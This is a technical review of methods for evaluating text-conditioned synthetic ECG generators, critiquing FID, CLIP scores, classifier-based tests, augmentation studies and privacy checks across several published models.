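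The DiffuSETS model takes one or more report statements and the patient's sex, age and heart rate. A language model turns the statements into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. A diffusion model then uses the embedding and patient details to generate a compressed ECG of 512 numbers. A variational autoencoder (VAE), trained to compress ECGs into codes that follow a simple random distribution, expands these numbers into a full ECG. The full ECG has 1,024 samples per lead over ten seconds, or one about every 10 ms, so PR intervals of 190 and 210 ms differ by only two samples.

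Lai and colleagues used 794,372 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG and also tested the model on PTB-XL without retraining it.

### Signal level: comparing two collections

Lai and colleagues avoid average error because the beats in a generated ECG may come earlier or later than those in a real one. They instead use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which, like the measure by Tang and colleagues, compares features that a trained network, the encoder, extracts from each ECG. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the features of real ECGs, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those of generated ones, then

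$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single feature, the FID is $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$. Suppose the feature is heart rate, and half of the real patients have a rate of 50 and half have a rate of 110. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 30. A model whose rates follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has an FID of 0, even though no real patient has its most common rate, 80.

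Precision and recall in feature space catch some of what FID misses. They share their names with the classifier scores but measure something else. Around each real ECG $x$, draw a ball that reaches to its third-nearest real neighbor, at distance $r_3(x)$. Precision is the share of generated ECGs that fall inside at least one of these balls:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|G|}\,\big|\{g \in G : \lVert g - x\rVert \le r_3(x) \text{ for some } x \in X\}\big|,$$

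where $X$ holds the features of the real ECGs and $G$ those of the generated ones. Recall swaps the two sets, so it is the share of real ECGs that lie close to generated ones. A model that produces only a few convincing patterns has high precision and low recall.

Rare conditions have little effect on recall too. If 1 percent of the real ECGs show complete AV block and the model never produces one, recall drops by at most about 0.01. The ball around an unusual real ECG is large because its neighbors are distant, so an implausible generated ECG can fall inside it and count as precise.

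All these measures depend on the encoder. If it gives two ECGs the same features, none of the measures can distinguish those ECGs. An encoder that learned to recognize rhythms might ignore ST level, and then FID could be 0 even if every patient's ST segments were wrong. Researchers could test this by taking real ECGs, flattening the ST segments or halving the voltages, and checking whether FID rises. They also can't compare FID values across encoders. Chung and colleagues report 7.17 for their model and Lai and colleagues report 23.6 for theirs, but the features differ, so the numbers don't show which model is better.

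Even with a perfect encoder, none of these scores could show whether an ECG matches its own report, which is also the weakness of Tang and colleagues' measure.

### Feature level: the requested heart rate

The heart-rate check does compare each ECG with its own request. It is the mean absolute error over $n$ ECGs,

$$\text{MAE}_{HR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lvert HR_i^{\text{requested}} - HR_i^{\text{generated}}\big\rvert,$$

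and needs only a program that finds R waves. An average of 4 beats per minute can mean that every ECG is off by 4, or that one in ten is off by 40 because the program counted tall T waves as extra beats. A perfectly regular ECG at the right rate also passes when the report asks for atrial fibrillation.

Without the patient details, the generated heart rates clustered around 55, 80 and 110 beats per minute. Lai and colleagues link these clusters to the phrases "sinus bradycardia", "sinus rhythm" and "sinus tachycardia", which indicate slow, normal and fast rates. The model had therefore learned to associate each phrase with a heart rate.

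This level leaves out sex and age because both are hard to measure from an ECG. In a separate test, a network estimated the age of the heart from real ECGs and from ECGs generated from the same patients' details and reports. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.594, so they share about 35 percent of their variance.

### Diagnostic level: the CLIP score

The CLIP score takes its name from contrastive language-image pretraining, a method for matching pictures with captions. Here, one encoder processes ECGs and another processes reports. Training makes the features of an ECG similar to those of its own report and different from those of other reports. The score for a generated ECG is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features,

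$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{R_{\text{text}} \cdot R_{\text{ECG}}}{\lVert R_{\text{text}}\rVert\,\lVert R_{\text{ECG}}\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

Both encoders have to capture the diagnosis. The ECG encoder must detect a long PR interval, and the text encoder must distinguish "infarct" from "no infarct". *Generation of Chest CT pulmonary Nodule Images by Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the same concern by adding a score from BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model, because the usual CLIP model was trained on general images and has limited ability to interpret medical terms.

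### The levels disagree

Lai and colleagues retrained DiffuSETS without the patient details, without the VAE and without both:

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Heart-rate error (bpm) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIMIC-IV-ECG** | | | | | |
| DiffuSETS | 23.6 | 0.947 | 0.847 | 4.15 | 0.812 |
| No patient details | 51.1 | 0.942 | 0.841 | 12.25 | 0.799 |
| No VAE | 48.9 | 0.894 | 0.661 | 7.04 | 0.840 |
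| Neither | 93.8 | 0.893 | 0.614 | 13.29 | 0.811 |
| **PTB-XL** | | | | | |
| DiffuSETS | 27.6 | 0.821 | 0.861 | 6.73 | 0.795 |
| No patient details | 41.2 | 0.756 | 0.881 | 13.29 | 0.788 |
| No VAE | 32.5 | 0.734 | 0.598 | 9.53 | 0.830 |
| Neither | 77.5 | 0.670 | 0.536 | 13.52 | 0.776 |

On MIMIC-IV-ECG, removing the VAE raises the FID from 23.6 to 48.9 and the heart-rate error from 4.15 to 7.04. Yet the CLIP score improves from 0.812 to 0.840, and it also improves on PTB-XL. The model with neither component is the worst of the four on every measure except the CLIP score, which is 0.811 on MIMIC-IV-ECG, almost the same as the full model's.

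Lower variety among the generated ECGs may explain part of this. Real ECGs with the same report differ in many ways that the report doesn't mention, and these differences make their features match the text's less closely. A model that generates a textbook ECG every time avoids these differences, so its ECGs could even score higher than real ones. The drop in recall from 0.847 to 0.661 fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

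A CLIP score is also hard to interpret without reference values. One is the score of real ECGs paired with their own reports, which was only 0.701 for the encoders that Chung and colleagues used. Another is the score of real ECGs paired with other patients' reports. If most reports mention sinus rhythm, these mismatched pairs may also score well, which would make 0.812 less impressive.

### What a CLIP score says about a diagnosis

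A CLIP score measures overall similarity, so a model can lose a serious finding at little cost. Suppose a report makes five statements, one of them an infarction, and each has its own direction in feature space, at right angles to the others and with equal weight. An ECG that shows everything except the infarction has a score of

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{5}\times\sqrt{4}} = 0.894.$$

If one patient in twenty has such a report and the model is otherwise perfect, the average score is 0.995, even though the model has missed every infarction. The loss of 0.005 is less than a fifth of what DiffuSETS gained by dropping its VAE. Real features are less simple than this, but long reports are common. According to *ECGTwin*, each ECG in MIMIC-IV-ECG comes with 1 to 17 statements.

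A fixed classifier for infarction would find none of these cases, for a recall of 0. Because it tests for a named condition, researchers can count its errors on generated ECGs and compare them with its errors on real ones. However, it covers only the conditions it was trained on, while a CLIP score can respond to anything in the report. *ECG-LENS* (2026) uses a similar approach for the reverse task of writing a report from an ECG. It uses four fixed classifiers to extract diagnoses from the generated and reference reports, because measures of shared words can miss clinical errors.

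Chung and colleagues used both kinds of check. They asked their model, Auto-TTE, for normal ECGs and five abnormal findings, and a classifier that had learned from real ECGs scored the results:

| ECGs | Mean AUROC | AUROC, right bundle branch block | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.986 | 0.977 | 0.701 |
| Auto-TTE | 0.857 | 0.841 | 0.644 |
| Adapted speech model (Tacotron 2 with HiFi-GAN) | 0.834 | 0.894 | 0.621 |

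Auto-TTE's ECGs reach 92 percent of the real ECGs' CLIP score, but the classifier ranks 14 percent of pairs of its ECGs in the wrong order, ten times the share for real ones. Of the two models, Auto-TTE has the better CLIP score but is clearly worse than the other at right bundle branch block.

The two checks can also rank models differently overall. Without patient details, Auto-TTE had an AUROC of 0.832 and a CLIP score of 0.591. With a simpler decoder instead, it had a lower AUROC (0.817) but a higher CLIP score (0.610). The AUROC gap is small compared with the variation between repeated tests, so this is weak evidence on its own.

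Lai and colleagues also asked cardiologists whether each of 100 generated ECGs matched every statement in its report, and 76 did (95 percent interval 67 to 83). This is a stricter test than a CLIP score, because one missing finding counts as a failure. But the reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG come from the recording machines, and cardiologists would also reject some of the reports paired with real ECGs. Without the same check on real ECGs, it is unclear how many of the 24 failures are due to the model.

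A finding is much weaker evidence when the reader already expects to see it. Lai and colleagues present an ECG generated for a 96-year-old man whose report lists an anterior infarction of undetermined age. They point to changes in the ST segment and T wave as possible signs of infarction, but don't say whether the R waves in V1 to V4 are unusually small, which would suggest an old one. A blinded reader, or a program that measures those waves, would give a more reliable answer. Other requested findings can be checked in the same way. For example, if the report says first-degree AV block, a program can check whether the PR interval exceeds 200 ms.

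### When the judge learned from the same data

A generator and the CLIP encoders used to score its ECGs can learn the same mistakes if they are trained on the same data. Suppose a hospital's machines often print "possible infarct" when a technician has placed the chest electrodes too high. The generator learns to draw the resulting pattern when a report mentions an infarct, and the encoders learn to match that pattern with the word. The generated ECG then gets a high score even though it shows the effect of misplaced electrodes.

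The judge and the generator can also share a text representation. In DiffuSETS, the generator receives a language model's embedding of the report, and the judge's text side starts from such an embedding too. If the embedding barely distinguishes "old infarct" from "acute infarct", the generator can't reproduce the difference and the judge can't penalize its absence. *Model Card for DiffuSETS* shows that Lai distributes the judge and the generator together. This helps others repeat the test but also makes it easy for them to miss the same errors. Testing on PTB-XL changes the reports and the patients but keeps the same judge.

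*ECGTwin* contains a clearer case of this problem. Its model takes a patient's earlier ECG and a new condition, and generates what the patient's ECG might look like under that condition. A network called the Individual Base Extractor summarizes what is particular to the patient and passes the summary to the generator. The study then uses the same extractor to test whether the output still resembles the patient. ECGTwin scores 0.333 for three patients, against 0.241 for a version of DiffuSETS that also receives the earlier ECG. The comparison favors ECGTwin because its generator learned to follow the same features that the extractor measures.

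A judge model from another hospital and research group would be more convincing. HMP Global Learning Network's *New AI ECG Model Detects Acute MI With Fewer Labeled Examples* (2026) describes ECG-CLIP, which Scripps Research trained on over 1.7 million ECGs. Such a model could serve as the judge if its training data don't overlap with the generator's.

### ECGTwin: the same levels, the same disagreements

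*ECGTwin* reuses the three levels from DiffuSETS for its main evaluation. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, one version of the model has an FID of 18, a heart-rate error of 7.31 and a CLIP score of 0.784. A simplified version has a far worse FID (175) but a better heart-rate error (4.63) and nearly the same CLIP score (0.780). Someone who needs ECGs at a specified heart rate might prefer the simplified version, unless they also need a realistic collection.

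The CLIP score looks less reliable on PTB-XL. LAVQ, an older model, misses the requested heart rate by 39.8 beats per minute on average, while the adapted DiffuSETS misses it by 13.8. Yet LAVQ has the higher CLIP score, 0.718 against 0.689. The normal range, from 60 to 100, is only 40 beats wide, so errors as large as LAVQ's often turn a normal rate into a slow or fast one. Because the CLIP score barely changes with such errors, it can't reliably check even the simplest diagnoses.

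The study suggests that CLIP scores are lower on PTB-XL because many of its reports are in German, which the text encoder may handle less well. If so, the scores partly reflect how well the encoder processes German.

### SE-Diff and the missing counterpart

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *SE-Diff*, add intervals and wave shapes to the evaluation. Their diffusion model learns partly from equations that simulate a heartbeat, and it also receives a summary based on the records of similar patients. The table gives median errors, apparently in milliseconds and, for ST level, in millivolts:

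| Feature | DiffuSETS, MIMIC-IV-ECG | SE-Diff, MIMIC-IV-ECG | DiffuSETS, PTB-XL | SE-Diff, PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR interval | 14.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| QRS duration | 11.7 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| QT interval | 8.2 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| P-wave duration | 5.6 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| T-wave duration | 8.7 | 6.8 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| ST level | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Doctors measure these quantities, so the table is more informative than an FID. But calculating an error requires a true value, which Wang and colleagues take from a real ECG recorded under the same condition. For the request "sinus rhythm, male, 65 years, 94 beats per minute", that value comes from one man's ECG, although thousands of ECGs would fit the request.

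SE-Diff's PR error of 3.9 ms is surprisingly small for ECGs generated from a text description. Among the healthy people in the study by Presacan and colleagues, the PR interval had a standard deviation of 23 ms. If the values follow a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone would give a median error of about 16 ms, and a perfect generator that draws a new plausible value for each person would have a median error of about 22 ms. Even the network that received the patient's real lead I, where the PR interval is visible, had a median error of roughly 9 ms. SE-Diff's error is therefore hard to explain if it was measured patient by patient. It may instead be the difference between typical values for groups of ECGs, which is a much easier test.

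Wang and colleagues also report pointwise errors between the generated ECG and the real one. The artificial heartbeat from earlier shows what these can mean. Suppose a model reproduces the beat and the heart rate perfectly, but its ten seconds begin at a random moment in the heartbeat. The two voltages at any instant are then independent draws from the same beat, so the expected squared error is twice the beat's variance:

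$$E\big[(x - \hat{x})^2\big] = 2\sigma^2 = 2 \times 0.0333 \approx 0.067 \text{ mV}^2.$$

A flat line at the mean voltage has an error of only $\sigma^2$, or 0.033 mV². The mean absolute error, which Wang and colleagues use, is also lower for a flat line at the baseline (0.105 mV) than for the perfect beats (0.156 mV). Unless a program first lines up the beats, a lower error can therefore mean smaller waves or less noise rather than a better ECG. Wang and colleagues describe one generated ECG as cleaner than the real one, and removing noise would lower the error without making the diagnosis more correct.

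The paper's ablation shows that pointwise error measures rhythm poorly. Removing a training term that ties the output to a real heartbeat raised the heart-rate error from 8.4 to 23.5 beats per minute, but raised the mean absolute error only from 0.092 to 0.095. The CLIP score, as a fraction of the score for real ECGs, fell only from 0.947 to 0.939.

Heart-rate errors also vary between studies of the same model. Wang and colleagues measured an error of 13.3 beats per minute for DiffuSETS on MIMIC-IV-ECG, while Lai and colleagues reported 4.15. The higher error is close to what Lai and colleagues found when they gave the model no patient details, so the requested heart rate may not have reached the model in the later test. That test generated only 100 ECGs per setting, which could also contribute to the difference, as could a different program for detecting beats.

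To make FID less dependent on the encoder, Wang and colleagues divide the distance between two halves of the real ECGs by the sum of that distance and the distance from generated to real ECGs. They treat higher values as better, but a score of 0.5 already means that the generated ECGs are as close to the real ones as the two real halves are to each other. SE-Diff scores 0.951, which would mean that the distance from its ECGs to the real ones is about 1/19 of the distance between the real halves. Small samples and matched conditions may explain some of this, but copying real ECGs would also push the score toward 1.

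SE-Diff also ranked above DiffuSETS when either the ECG encoder or the text encoder was replaced. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one encoder, but it doesn't show that any of the encoders responds when an ECG loses the diagnosis.

For both the pointwise errors and the intervals, a better reference would be the difference between the ECGs of two real patients with the same report, age, sex and heart rate. Generated ECGs should differ from real ones by about that much. A much larger difference would suggest that the generated ECGs are unrealistic, and a much smaller one would suggest that the model averaged or copied real ECGs, or used information about the patient that the report doesn't contain.

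## Testing a classifier on synthetic ECGs and training one on them

If a generator takes a list of diagnoses instead of a text report, researchers can test its ECGs with an ordinary classifier, whose errors are easier to interpret than a CLIP score. In *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models*, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2023) used classifiers to test a model called SSSD-ECG in two ways. A classifier trained on real ECGs diagnosed the synthetic ones, and a classifier trained only on synthetic ECGs diagnosed real patients. SSSD-ECG did very well on the first test and much worse on the second.

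### How the two tests work

SSSD-ECG is a diffusion model whose layers can capture patterns over a long signal. Its input for each ECG is a list of 71 yes-or-no entries, one for every statement in PTB-XL, so an ECG can have several diagnoses. The model generates leads I and aVF and the six chest leads, and the other four are calculated with exact formulas.

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff trained the model on the first eight parts of PTB-XL. They then made a synthetic copy of the whole dataset by generating one new ECG for each real one, with the same statements. They did the same with two GANs, WaveGAN and Pulse2Pulse, which they had adapted to accept the statements. The score is the macro AUROC over all 71 statements:

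| Generator | Train on real, test on synthetic | Train on synthetic, test on real | Train and test on synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveGAN, adapted | 0.649 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Pulse2Pulse, adapted | 0.708 | 0.597 | 0.995 |
| SSSD-ECG | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.982 |

The baseline, a classifier trained and tested on real ECGs, scored 0.932.

Both tests are older than SSSD-ECG. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) introduced them for medical signals in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. They call the first test TRTS (train on real, test on synthetic) and the second TSTR (train on synthetic, test on real). Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, call them GAN-test and GAN-train, respectively.

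### What each test detects

Suppose that half the ECGs in a dataset are normal, a quarter show an infarction of the heart's front wall and a quarter show one of its lower wall. The only labels are "normal" and "infarction", and a classifier trained on the real ECGs makes no mistakes. Three faulty generators would then get these AUROCs:

| What the generator does | Train on real, test on synthetic | Train on synthetic, test on real | Train and test on synthetic |
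|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one perfect front-wall infarction for every request for an infarction | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Draws perfect, varied ECGs but gives one in five the wrong label | 0.80 | close to 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Always draws a normal ECG, and adds a faint hum if the request is for an infarction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The repeated infarction is easy to recognize, so a classifier trained on real ECGs labels it correctly every time. A classifier trained on the synthetic ECGs has no examples of lower-wall infarction. It ranks real front-wall infarctions above normal ECGs but ranks lower-wall infarctions no better than chance, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Hyland and colleagues prefer training on synthetic data and testing on real data because the reverse test doesn't penalize a generator that produces only a few patterns.

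Wrong labels have the opposite effect. The predictions of the classifier trained on real ECGs differ from every wrong label, which lowers the AUROC to 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.80. But a classifier trained on enough of these ECGs can still learn the right rule, because four in five labels are correct.

The generator that adds a hum fails both tests, as would one that flattened every ST segment. The hum-adding generator gets a perfect score only when the classifier is both trained and tested on synthetic ECGs, because the classifier can learn to recognize the hum.

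The two GANs come closest to this last pattern. Their ECGs differ consistently between diagnoses, since classifiers trained on them score at least 0.979 on other ECGs from the same GAN. On real ECGs, those classifiers score only 0.582 and 0.597, little better than guessing. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff suggest that GANs tend to cover only part of the variety in real ECGs, which could explain these low scores. It would not explain why a classifier trained on real ECGs scores only 0.649 and 0.708 on the GANs' ECGs, because that classifier would recognise good examples even if they varied little. Many of the GANs' ECGs must have shown the requested diagnosis badly or not at all.

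### Why synthetic ECGs can be easier to diagnose than real ones

The classifier trained on real ECGs scored slightly higher on ECGs generated by SSSD-ECG (0.943) than on real ones (0.932). Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff find this encouraging because developers could use synthetic ECGs to screen diagnostic programs before testing them on private patient data.

One less favorable possibility is that the generator produces a typical case every time, whereas a real ECG can have a wrong label or show only a faint sign of the disease. The generator may also have copied some of its training ECGs. The classifier was trained on the same eight parts of PTB-XL, so those ECGs would be in its training data too. Shmelkov and colleagues treat a score well above the real-data baseline as a sign of such memorization. A gap of 0.012 is too small to show which explanation is right.

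A small test with one cardiologist fits the idea that the synthetic ECGs were more typical. The cardiologist saw 22 pairs, each with one real and one synthetic ECG, and called 5 of the synthetic ECGs and 5 of the real ones synthetic, an accuracy of 50 percent. The cardiologist also judged that 15 of the synthetic ECGs matched their statements, but only 10 of the real ones did.

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff conclude that the synthetic ECGs match their labels very well. But the difference of 23 percentage points has a 95 percent interval of roughly −6 to 47 if the readings are independent. The cardiologist also rejected the labels of more than half of the real ECGs. If the synthetic ECGs are clearer than real ones, they are a poor choice for screening diagnostic programs, because a program that recognizes only textbook cases would pass.

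### What a synthetic dataset is worth in real ECGs

It is hard to judge how serious the gap is between an AUROC of 0.840 after training on synthetic ECGs and 0.932 after training on real ones. Shmelkov and colleagues suggest a more intuitive measure, which is the smallest number of real training examples that would give the same score as the synthetic ones.

*High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (Sahoo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier trained on one of the eight real parts of PTB-XL had an AUROC of 0.901, and one trained on all eight had 0.927. Training on the eight synthetic parts gave 0.840, so by this measure they were less useful for training than a single real part of about 2,200 ECGs.

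Sahoo and colleagues also repeated the test of SSSD-ECG and got a much worse result. Their classifier trained only on its synthetic ECGs had an AUROC of 0.541 (± 0.074), barely better than guessing. Their real-data baseline nearly matches the original 0.932, so the classifier and the test patients probably don't explain the difference. The team may have trained the generator or sampled from it differently, but the large discrepancy makes the 0.840 less certain.

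Their own model, MIDT-ECG, has the same design as SSSD-ECG but adds a training objective that compares spectrograms, which show how the strength of each frequency changes over time. They added it because MSE treats every sample separately. It made the relations between leads much closer to those in real ECGs. They calculated the PCC for every pair of leads in the real ECGs and again in the synthetic ones, and the average absolute difference between the two sets fell from 0.140 for SSSD-ECG to 0.042 for MIDT-ECG.

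However, a classifier trained only on MIDT-ECG's output reached an AUROC of just 0.640 (± 0.094). Synthetic ECGs' leads can relate to each other correctly on average even if the ECGs don't show the diagnoses in their labels.

Another of their measures, the signal-to-noise ratio, is even less informative about quality. It compares a synthetic ECG with a real one that has the same labels, and counts every difference as noise. As calculated earlier for the artificial heartbeat, two ECGs with unrelated timing have an expected squared error of twice the signal's variance, which corresponds to a ratio of 10 log₁₀(1/2) = −3.0 decibels. SSSD-ECG scored −3.1, about the same as two unrelated ECGs. A version that also received the patient's age scored −1.3, but a generator could reach that figure just by producing smaller waves.

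Training only on synthetic data often gives poor results in other fields too. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes an experiment in which training a classifier only on images from a leading GAN reduced its accuracy by 27.9 percent, a loss that FID did not predict. Folguera-Profitós (2026) reviewed 160 medical-image studies in October 2026 and found that training only on synthetic images generally worked worse than training on real ones.

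### Baselines that make the loss look larger or smaller

Battiston, Sassi and Rivolta (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of CycleGAN Generated ECG Data for Myocardial Infarction Classification*, ran both tests on a GAN that turns normal heartbeats into heartbeats that show infarction, and back. A classifier trained on real heartbeats correctly classified 89 percent of real heartbeats and 81 percent of synthetic ones. One trained on synthetic heartbeats correctly classified 62 percent of real ones.

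Battiston and colleagues compare this 62 percent with the same classifier's 98 percent accuracy on synthetic heartbeats. The comparison shows that the classifier generalizes badly, but not how well training on real heartbeats would have worked. The 89 percent is the baseline for that, and using it reduces the loss from 36 to 27 points. This baseline had an advantage, since the real training set was more than three times as large. It may also be too high, because Battiston and colleagues split the heartbeats at random and don't mention keeping each patient's heartbeats together. If heartbeats from one patient were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could have partly relied on recognizing the patient.

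They also measured ST levels, which differed significantly between real and synthetic heartbeats for all three diagnoses. A classifier can therefore correctly classify 81 percent of synthetic heartbeats even when their ST levels, which doctors use to diagnose an infarction, are unrealistic.

The share of sick patients in the test set can distort a comparison as well. Pöhl, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Realistic Multi-Beat ECG Signals*, build long ECGs in steps. One model generates single heartbeats, another generates a plausible sequence of intervals and wave heights, and a program then picks a fitting heartbeat for each place in the sequence. They trained four kinds of classifier to detect abnormal rhythms in pieces of five heartbeats and tested them on real ECGs:

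| Training data | F1, normal | F1, abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Real ECGs | 0.906 | 0.778 |
| Assembled from synthetic heartbeats | 0.956 | 0.479 |
| Generated in one piece by a diffusion model (BRIDGE) | 0.222 | 0.470 |

Pöhl and colleagues' claim that their method comes close to real training data holds for normal ECGs, but for abnormal ones the method is hardly better than BRIDGE.

The size of the loss is uncertain, however. The published precision and recall imply that about 32 percent of the test ECGs were abnormal for the classifiers trained on real data, but only about 8 percent for those trained on assembled ECGs. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over four classifiers, but they suggest that the test sets were different. False alarms lower F1 more when fewer ECGs are abnormal. With the same error rates and 32 percent abnormal ECGs, the F1 of 0.479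 would be about 0.64. Recall doesn't depend on the share of abnormal ECGs, and it fell from 0.735 to 0.526.

### Adding synthetic ECGs to real ones

Most hospitals that want synthetic ECGs already have some real ones. They can train a classifier on both, which is called augmentation. Augmentation works if this classifier performs better than one trained only on the real ECGs.

Adding synthetic ECGs to the training data hardly improved the classifier in the experiments by Sahoo and colleagues. Training on all eight real parts of the data gave an AUROC of 0.927. Adding between one and eight synthetic parts from MIDT-ECG gave 0.928 to 0.931, which is within the margin of error. When real ECGs were scarce, training on one real part gave 0.901, and adding eight synthetic parts gave 0.902.

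Sahoo and colleagues see the second result as strong evidence that synthetic data can fill gaps when real data are scarce. But the classifier did equally well without the synthetic ECGs. The generator also seems to have learned from all eight real parts, so a hospital with only one could not have trained it.

Adding synthetic ECGs to real training data can make a classifier worse. When Hesp and Van Smeden added ECGs from a physical simulation, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.93. After a GAN had made the simulated ECGs look more like real ones, the AUROC was 0.95. Average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, was 0.79 with real data alone, 0.68 with the raw simulations added and 0.81 with the altered ones added. The real-only baseline is needed to see that the GAN's improvement in AUROC, from 0.93 to 0.95, still left the classifier below the 0.96 it reached without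 synthetic data.

An augmentation study therefore needs these controls:

- A classifier trained on the real data alone, with the same design and the same effort spent on tuning.
- A test set of real ECGs from patients whom the classifier has never seen.
- A generator that has not seen those patients either. If it has, its synthetic ECGs can carry their features into the classifier's training data.
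- A generator trained only on the real ECGs that the simulated hospital would have.

Another useful comparison is with simpler ways of using the same data, such as repeating the rare cases or adding noise to them. A synthetic ECG depends only on the request, random noise and the ECGs that the generator learned from. As with reconstruction, it can't add to the information that those ECGs contain about a disease.

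Some researchers filter the synthetic ECGs before training. Sahoo and colleagues keep only those whose requested label is confirmed by a classifier trained on real ECGs, and report that this helps, especially when real data are scarce. Only a little over half of their synthetic ECGs passed. Filtering removes mislabeled ECGs, but also correct ones that look unusual, so the remaining set may be less varied. A high score from the same classifier is then meaningless, because it was used to select the ECGs. *Graph-Based ECG Synthesis with Activation-Consistency Certification and Diagnostics-Aware Morphology Curation* (2026) instead filters simulated ECGs by wave shape, and accepted 658 of 2,000 from the better of its two simulation methods.

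### Has the generator copied its patients?

Many researchers make synthetic ECGs so that hospitals can share data without exposing patients. A generator that stores and returns real ECGs would defeat this purpose but could still do very well in both classifier tests.

A simple check for copying is to compare each synthetic ECG with the training ECGs and with an equal number of real ECGs left out of training. If the generator hasn't copied the training ECGs, the closest match should come from the training set about half the time.

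This average can hide a serious leak. Suppose the generator produces 17,441 ECGs, as many as the training set contains, and ten are exact copies of patients' recordings. The share whose closest match is a training ECG then rises only from 50 to 50.03 percent, although ten patients are exposed. Patients with rare diseases are probably at greatest risk, because the generator has few other examples to learn from. Researchers should therefore also check the closest individual matches. They should align the beats before comparing ECGs, because small shifts in time inflate MSE and could hide a copy.

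Sahoo and colleagues report two privacy scores, for which lower is better. Membership inference risk measures how well an attacker could tell whether a patient's ECG was in the training data. Nearest-neighbor adversarial accuracy, in its usual form, measures how well distances between ECGs distinguish synthetic ones from real ones, and compares the result for unseen and training ECGs. A value near zero means the synthetic ECGs are no closer to the training data than to other patients' ECGs.

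| Model | Membership inference risk | Nearest-neighbor score | Error in correlations between leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSSD-ECG | 0.0099 | 0.0047 | 0.140 |
| SSSD-ECG with age | 0.0045 | 0.0178 | 0.124 |
| SSSD-ECG with sex | 0.0036 | 0.0026 | 0.267 |
| MIDT-ECG | 0.0081 | −0.0009 | 0.042 |

According to the paper's text, MIDT-ECG has the lowest value on both privacy scores, but two other versions have a lower membership inference risk. The version with the lowest risk also has the worst relations between leads. A generator that produced pure noise would get excellent privacy scores, so these scores are useful only alongside measures of quality.

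None of these scores guarantees privacy, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee by adding noise during training, which limits how much any single patient's data can influence the model. Hyland and colleagues tried it in 2017 with data from intensive care patients.

### A learned quality score

Classifier tests and FID judge a whole collection. Russo, Rebelo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High-Fidelity ECG Generation*, wanted a score for each synthetic ECG, so they trained five small networks to sort signals into four quality classes and averaged their answers. The training examples were:

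1. simple waves with noise, which don't resemble an ECG
2. output of a barely trained GAN, with R waves but little else
3. output of SSSD-ECG with visible errors
4. real ECGs from PTB-XL

This evaluator classified 99.99 percent of signals correctly, but the task was mostly easy, since a noisy sine wave looks little like an ECG. The hardest class had only 176 examples, which Russo and colleagues picked by hand, while each of the others had about 10,000.

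A harder test used 20 ECGs, 10 real and 10 from SSSD-ECG. The evaluator classified 7 of the real ECGs and 7 of the synthetic ones as real, so it was right half the time. Three clinical readers (a cardiologist, an internist and a final-year medical student) took the same test. By majority vote, they judged 8 of the real ECGs and 8 of the synthetic ones to be real. Russo and colleagues interpret the similar results as support for the evaluator and as a sign that the synthetic ECGs are realistic. However, a coin toss would often give similar numbers, and one reader called all 20 ECGs real.

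The two readers whose diagnoses were available disagreed about the synthetic ECGs they had accepted as real. Russo and colleagues suspect that the generator doesn't properly follow the requested diagnosis. The evaluator can't detect this because it isn't given the requested diagnosis.

They also ran both classifier tests, using five diagnostic groups and a simpler type of classifier. The macro F1 was 0.566 when the classifier was trained and tested on real ECGs, 0.570 when it was trained on real ECGs and tested on synthetic ones, and 0.408 when it was trained on synthetic ECGs and tested on real ones. These results resemble those of the example generator that repeats one good infarction. Precision and recall in feature space are consistent with this. Even after Russo and colleagues had improved the generator's settings, precision was 0.94 but recall was 0.03, so most of the real variety was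 missing. The evaluator's scores correlated with precision at 0.88, so a high score is not evidence of variety.

### A common test for several generators

Studies of synthetic ECGs use such different measures that their results are hard to compare. *FlowECG* (Bondar, Babenko and colleagues, 2025), for example, keeps the design of SSSD-ECG but changes how it turns noise into an ECG, which reduces the number of steps from 200 to between 10 and 25. It compares the two models using distances between collections of ECGs, frequency content and a distance that allows for shifts in time. It neither tests a classifier on the synthetic ECGs nor trains one on them, so its results don't show whether the faster model's ECGs still match the requested diagnosis.

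To make such comparisons easier, Pedro Devogelaere developed *SynthECG* (2025), open-source software for training and testing four generators on PTB-XL: the two adapted GANs, SSSD-ECG and a related diffusion model called DSAT-ECG. According to the project's own page, it came from a master's thesis at KU Leuven in Belgium, written because the field had no standard, reproducible evaluation.

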